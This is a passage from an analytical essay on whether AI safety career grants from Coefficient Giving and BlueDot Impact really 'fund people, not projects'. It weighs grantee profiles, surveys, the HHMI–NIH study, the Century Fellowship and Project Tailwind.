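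Staff time doesn't seem to have become much less scarce. By Bergal's figures, the team gave about $14 million for each of its 11 staff in 2025, compared with about $15 million each in 2021. But Bergal, who in 2021 thought capacity-building several times more valuable than technical grants, now finds the opportunities in technical AI safety significantly better than they were then. Because money has better uses, spending it inefficiently costs more, and in the example an hour would be worth fewer dollars. Zabel's argument may still favour career grants, but it needs a new estimate of *v*.

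### BlueDot Impact joins the evaluation

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and grant programmes in AI safety. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. BlueDot has experience of similar applicants, but it is among the biggest grantees of Bergal's team, so it isn't a fully independent check on the team's judgement.

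BlueDot supervises its own career-change grants more closely. According to *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time transition and aims to decide in about two weeks. Recipients send weekly updates on what they have produced and learned, and discuss with staff whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Recipients who find a full-time job return any unspent money. By November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 of these grants, totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. BlueDot's *Grants* lists another 1,359 awards of up to $20,000 for smaller projects, with an average of about $3,200.

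Open Philanthropy's programme was originally meant to fund graduate study, whereas BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a doctorate because it thinks most people have a more direct route into the work. Coefficient Giving judges need mainly by whether the applicant could get the money elsewhere. BlueDot considers how the money would change the applicant's transition, including its timing and ambition, which is closer to measuring the grant's counterfactual effect.

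Weekly updates should reveal a failing plan sooner and would give BlueDot a much better record of what recipients do. They also use up the staff time that Zabel hoped to save. If staff spent half an hour a week reading and replying, a six-month grant would take about 13 hours of their time after the decision, plus the longer conversations. That may be worthwhile for a $63,000 grant but is hard to justify for one of $3,200.

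### Four careers that went well

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients, all of whom now work on AI or its risks. One of them, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a BlueDot course. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She later co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. She also joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

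Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, planned to use his grant for introductory projects in technical AI safety. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then offered him an internship, and Coefficient Giving supported his decision to drop his plan and accept. During the internship he built a test of how well AI agents design proteins using biological software, and SecureBio hired him. Robi Rahman, who had worked in chemical engineering, used four months of part-time support for study and internships. He spent about two years as a data scientist at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and now works on technical governance at MIRI.

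Cecil Abungu received two grants, an exception to the rule that the grants are one-off. The first, in early 2020, gave him a year to move from constitutional law to AI governance. The second supports his doctorate at Cambridge. He also works for a programme in Africa that Coefficient Giving funds.

These are substantial careers, and anyone can examine Souly's research. But Coefficient Giving chose which four recipients to profile, and it doesn't say how many others left the field or never got into it. If its average grant were about the size of BlueDot's, $7.49 million would have paid for roughly 120 people, and the profiles would describe about 3% of them.

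The recipients' own estimates of the effect are modest. Cai thinks he would have made his move several months later without the grant. A Coefficient Giving staff member told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had made them useful much faster, though they would probably have reached AI governance anyway. A few extra months of good work can easily be worth the price of a grant, but they are a much smaller benefit than a whole career, and a funder that credits itself with the career will greatly overestimate its return.

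### Surveys of the people who stayed

Zabel's confidence in her team's earlier grants came partly from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff or advisers thought especially promising, and 217 answered questions about what had led them to their work. Rose acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the results were "primarily data about success stories". They contain very little about people who began pursuing this work and gave up, or who might have begun in other circumstances.

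The survey is also too early to be evidence about the career grants. Rose thought that most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, before the early-career programme existed. The survey supports Zabel's belief that organisations and student groups had helped bring people into the field, but she extended that belief to a different kind of funding.

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The survey found large differences, but influence was spread much more evenly than that, which is awkward for a hits-based funder. The advisers' ratings of the respondents themselves were far less even. Most respondents scored below 100 for the expected value of their careers, and a few scored much higher. These scores were quick guesses, but if they are roughly right, the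 hits are more likely to be particular people than particular programmes.

The team repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people. Bergal reports that 60% of them named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 14 people, about 4%, named Open Philanthropy itself. Some may have meant a career grant, but others may have meant its research or a job there.

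Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations it funds, and that people answering a funder's survey may have been thinking of its grantees. The essay's best testimony for personal grants comes from Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who said a grant meant "there was no excuse anymore" because it settled his worries about money and showed that someone believed in him. That grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, so his account is evidence for this kind of funding but not for Open Philanthropy's choices.

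None of this evidence includes a comparison group. Coefficient Giving could build one from its own files by following applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. Suppose it followed 100 people in each group, and after three years 60 of the accepted applicants and 45 of the rejected ones worked in the field. With an average grant of $50,000, it would have spent about $83,000 per grantee working in the field. But only 15 of those 60 would be there because of the grant, so each additional person would have cost about $333,000. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. A firm answer would require several years of applicants, but even a rough one would be better evidence than more profiles.

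### Modelled returns for career organisations

Another part of Coefficient Giving's work on careers is its Effective Giving & Careers fund. In 2026 the fund invited proposals from organisations that help people into useful work, having made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million since 2022. According to *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), 474 applied and 28 will share about $13.1 million. The fund had estimated only a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications.

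Most of the money goes to fellowships and job placements, and global health is the most common focus. The grants go to organisations and typically provide $100,000 to $300,000 in unrestricted support, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. The 28 awards were larger, averaging about $467,000.

Coefficient Giving estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, and calls the figure early and uncertain. At that rate, the $13.1 million would produce about $72 billion of benefit. The estimate is a forecast from models of what the organisations will achieve, covering about 85% of the funding, so it isn't evidence of results in the way that the careers of Souly and the others are. Coefficient Giving explicitly judged the career-advice programmes in this round on how many career changes they could bring about for their budget, which is the per-dollar measure that Zabel had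 moved away from in 2022.

The result of a model like this also depends on an assumption about how many of those changes would have happened without the grants. If the model assumed that the grants caused half of them and the true share was a tenth, a return of 5,500 times would fall to 1,100 times. Applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and Coefficient Giving is considering a project to set clearer standards.

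## How far this amounts to funding people instead of projects

A grant to an individual can still fund a project, if the recipient won it by proposing one and has to carry it out. A funder that strictly follows the rule "fund people, not projects" chooses recipients for their ability and judgement, lets them choose their work, and keeps paying if their plans change. That gives three tests, of selection, control and flexibility, and a funder may meet only some of them.

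Probably no funder passes all three completely. José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, describes the pure form of funding people as generous funding for life, whatever the scientist decides to study. The closest example he finds is Alfred Loomis, who paid for his own laboratory with profits from Wall Street. Ricón suggests that real funders mix funding for people and projects. He guesses that the mix is 80% projects and 20% people at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, and 30% projects and 70% people at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder.

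### The Howard Hughes study

The study that supporters of funding people cite most often compares scientists funded by HHMI and NIH. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, working paper 2009, journal article 2011) followed 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most got five years of support at first, usually with a renewal, and could change approach whenever one failed. The first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped received two more years of funding. NIH typically funded a defined project for three to five years and was much less forgiving at renewal.

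HHMI picked people who were already exceptional, so the economists compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped those in either group who had no plausible match, which left 69 and 348. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. By this method, HHMI support increased:

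- the number of papers by 39%
- papers among the 5% most cited by 55%
- papers among the 1% most cited by about 96%

The HHMI scientists also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues consider this evidence that freedom led the scientists to take more risks, because a funder that merely picked stars would expect more hits but not more flops. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the measure is a count of papers, and someone who publishes 39% more papers will normally have more bad ones too. The keywords on the HHMI scientists' later papers also overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones, which is better evidence that their behaviour changed.

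Ricón finds the 96% figure suspiciously large and points out that a simpler method, which doesn't reweight the prize winners, gives 43%. He thinks the simpler method is less prone to bias from trends that began before the appointments. The working paper argues the reverse, because the simpler method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, and HHMI scientists had been unusually productive just before their appointments. The lower figure isn't clearly better, but the result depends heavily on the method.

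Ricón's doubts about selection are harder to answer. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already averaged 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. HHMI's judges also looked closely at each nominee's work and plans, while the economists had only recorded facts such as publications and funding. By Ricón's account, those facts explained just 16% of the variation in who was successful. He compares the problem to picking fund managers with good recent returns. The lucky ones soon fall back to average while the skilled ones keep rising, though their records looked the same when they were picked. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the possibility that the judges were good at spotting scientists about to break new ground.

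The study is therefore decent evidence for combining careful selection, freedom and generous money, and weaker evidence for freedom alone. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH ones. Azoulay told MIT News that the study did not conclude that NIH should become HHMI, and called the work "the first word on the topic, not the last". Ricón reports that Azoulay is also unsure how far the model could scale, since HHMI supports a narrow elite of about 250 people.

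### From elite biologists to newcomers

HHMI's candidates had tenure or were on track for it, and their universities had nominated them. Once appointed, they typically led groups of 10 to 25 people. The judges could read years of their independent work. A software engineer who wants six months to try AI safety has usually done no comparable work in the field.

Most career grants also last less than a year, whereas the HHMI scientists pulled ahead of the prize winners only four to five years after their appointments. A newcomer whose experiment fails in the fourth month has little time to try another before looking for a job, so career grantees get little of the patience that may have helped the biologists.

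Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested the effect of patience more directly. They asked a national sample of American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and varied its size and length at random. Only tenured professors became more willing to take risks when the grant was longer. Untenured professors at least have a salary, so a newcomer with no job to return to probably wouldn't take more risks either. Realistic changes to a grant's size or length, of 15% to 30%, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

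Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design has more effect on who seeks it than on how recipients behave. This could still be a reason to offer newcomers generous terms, since a career programme exists largely to attract people who would otherwise do something else. But HHMI's supporters favour such terms for their effect on recipients' behaviour.

The analogy is better for people with a strong record in another field. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* (2019) argues that judging scientists on past performance can help them change fields, because they don't need to defend an unfamiliar project. Being judged this way would help a professor who wants a sabbatical to explore AI safety, though the funder would still be guessing that the professor's ability carries over.

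### The Century Fellowship

Open Philanthropy came closest to strictly funding people instead of projects with a fellowship that paid people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, staff mainly evaluated the candidate, not the planned activities. They looked for aptitude, ambition and commitment to problems that affect the long-term future. Applicants outlined what they might do without committing to it, and could apply while still very unsure. Fellows also received $10,000 a year for personal development, and those starting new organisations could get seed funding, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators.

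Fellows could drop the sketch, try something speculative or join an existing organisation, as long as they worked towards the fellowship's goals. They were free to choose among projects but not among causes. Anyone who lost interest in the goals could leave with three extra months of pay and return the rest of that year's money. At $100,000 a year, a fellow who left after six months would keep $75,000 and repay $25,000. (The published formula gives $75,000 as the repayment, but the explanation beside it makes clear that this is what the fellow keeps.)

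Open Philanthropy closed the fellowship to applications on 14 September 2023. It said this was mainly because staff had come to think that grants should be shorter, or tied to specific activities, "in almost all cases", so a separate programme was no longer a good use of their time. It said recent changes in the availability of funding were not the main reason.

The closure is good evidence that the funder lost faith in long, open-ended support as a general approach for people at this stage. The funder mentioned no results when explaining the decision, so the closure isn't evidence that the fellows did badly. If a hit can take decades to appear, the staff could not have counted all the hits when they decided.

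### Five schemes against the three tests

| Scheme | Selection: what counts? | Control: who chooses the work? | Flexibility: what if plans change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2016 ideal | The person, as judged by a trusted grantmaker | The recipient | Few or no conditions |
| HHMI investigators in the 1990s | Mainly past work, with some attention to future plans | The scientist | Free to switch; first review usually after five years |
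| Century Fellowship | Mainly the candidate | The fellow, within the funder's causes | Support continues within those causes; people who leave them repay part |
| Career grants | The person and a short plan | The applicant proposes, the funder approves | The funder has agreed to a new plan in at least one case |
| BlueDot's career-change grants | The proposed transition and what money would add to it | The recipient, in regular discussion with staff | Staff and recipient review the plan; unspent money goes back once the recipient finds a full-time job |

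The career grants allow more flexibility than their application form might suggest. Coefficient Giving kept supporting Bryce Cai when he gave up his planned projects to take an internship, though one case doesn't show how often staff agree to such changes. Grantees probably change plans often wherever funders allow it. Ricón cites interviews with 21 winners of NIH's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of fairly open support, and seven had changed their planned research.

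### Plans as evidence and plans as contracts

Giving recipients freedom makes most sense when they know more than the funder. Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with the story of Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of targeting genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

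Like Karnofsky's historical examples, Capecchi's story is well known because he succeeded, but it shows that expert reviewers can reject a hit that the scientist is better placed to judge. A newcomer to AI safety is rarely better placed than the grantmaker, who has probably read more of the research, knows more of the people and has seen similar plans fail.

Asking for a plan lets a stranger show how they think. Even 250 words can reveal whether a physicist understands what interpretability researchers do and has picked a first project that would teach them something. It may also be fairer. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, warn that funders who choose people on standard signs of achievement may reinforce existing advantages. An applicant with an ordinary CV can make up for it with a good plan. Parr and colleagues also warn that project grants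 may favour small advances and that milestones can stop people from adapting to what they discover.

A funder can use a plan to choose someone without holding them to it afterwards, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. Someone with the judgment to write a good plan may also recognize when to drop it for something better. For newcomers, this approach seems better than ignoring plans or enforcing them.

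Written plans are becoming weaker evidence because an AI model can write them. Suppose one applicant in ten is strong, and that 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones write a convincing plan. Then 31% of the convincing plans come from strong applicants. If AI help raises the figure for weak applicants to 60%, that share drops to 13%. For its 2026 call for founders, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Interviews are harder to fake, but the career programme interviews only some applicants.

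### Whether career grants are bets on hits

Karnofsky's advice to back strong leaders depends on a grantmaker being able to recognise them, usually from their track record. But most career grant recipients have not yet led anything in AI safety. The programme is hits-based only if a few recipients account for most of the good it does, and tolerating plans that will probably fail is not enough.

Whether a few recipients account for most of the benefit of career grants depends on what those recipients would have done without the money. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $60,000. Ninety-nine recipients enter the field six months sooner, and the funder values each head start at $100,000, or $9.9 million altogether. The last recipient founds an organisation worth $50 million and would never have entered the field without the grant. That one person accounts for 83% of the benefit, and the programme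 is clearly hits-based. But if the founder would have entered the field a year later anyway, and only a tenth of the organisation's value is due to the grant, the share drops to 34%. Most of the benefit then comes from ordinary head starts, and the programme looks more like a training subsidy.

The recipients' accounts mostly fit the view of the grants as a training subsidy, since they say the grants saved them months. None of the four published profiles is of someone who founded a major organisation, though all four are early in their careers. A single founder could change this conclusion, because the funder now spends so much on proven leaders. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is more than 20 times the $7.49 million listed for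 career grants from 2022 to 2025.

The career grants differ most from the approach in the 2016 essay in how well the grantmaker knows the recipient. Karnofsky expected deep knowledge of a field and its people to substitute for strong evidence, but staff often know a career grant applicant only from a few pages of application material. Keeping grants small limits the loss from a bad choice, but it doesn't make it easier to tell which newcomer will become exceptional.

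### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving tried a different way of finding exceptional people in September 2026, when it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* identifies top talent as the bottleneck and describes the ideal applicant as a "philanthropic founder". Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals. Promising candidates submit a proposal covering their track record, abilities and vision, and the best then pitch to staff.

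The funder has firm ideas about the work, even though much of this sounds like funding people. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* introduces a list of initiatives, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. Founders may propose something else, and the funder expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own, but every proposal must directly address catastrophic risks from AI.

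The head of the funder's AI governance team had described the thinking behind such a list in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Staff first identify a project that would fill an important gap, such as technology for verifying international AI treaties. They then look for a founder, persuade that person to take the money, and reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views. Karnofsky's ideal grant instead starts with a remarkable person. Tailwind tries hard to avoid funding the unremarkable people he warned against, but many of the plans still come from the funder.

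Founders probably have the most freedom to change direction early on, when the grants are relatively small. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, without having set up an organisation. If one idea does well, the founder can apply within three months for $2 million to $20 million to launch it, and the largest grants run to $200 million or more. To get these larger sums, the founder must convince the funder of a particular project.

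Coefficient Giving has also become quicker to trust its own grantmakers. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman has the kind of record that HHMI's judges looked for, though in mathematics rather than AI safety. But the grant is specifically for establishing an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.
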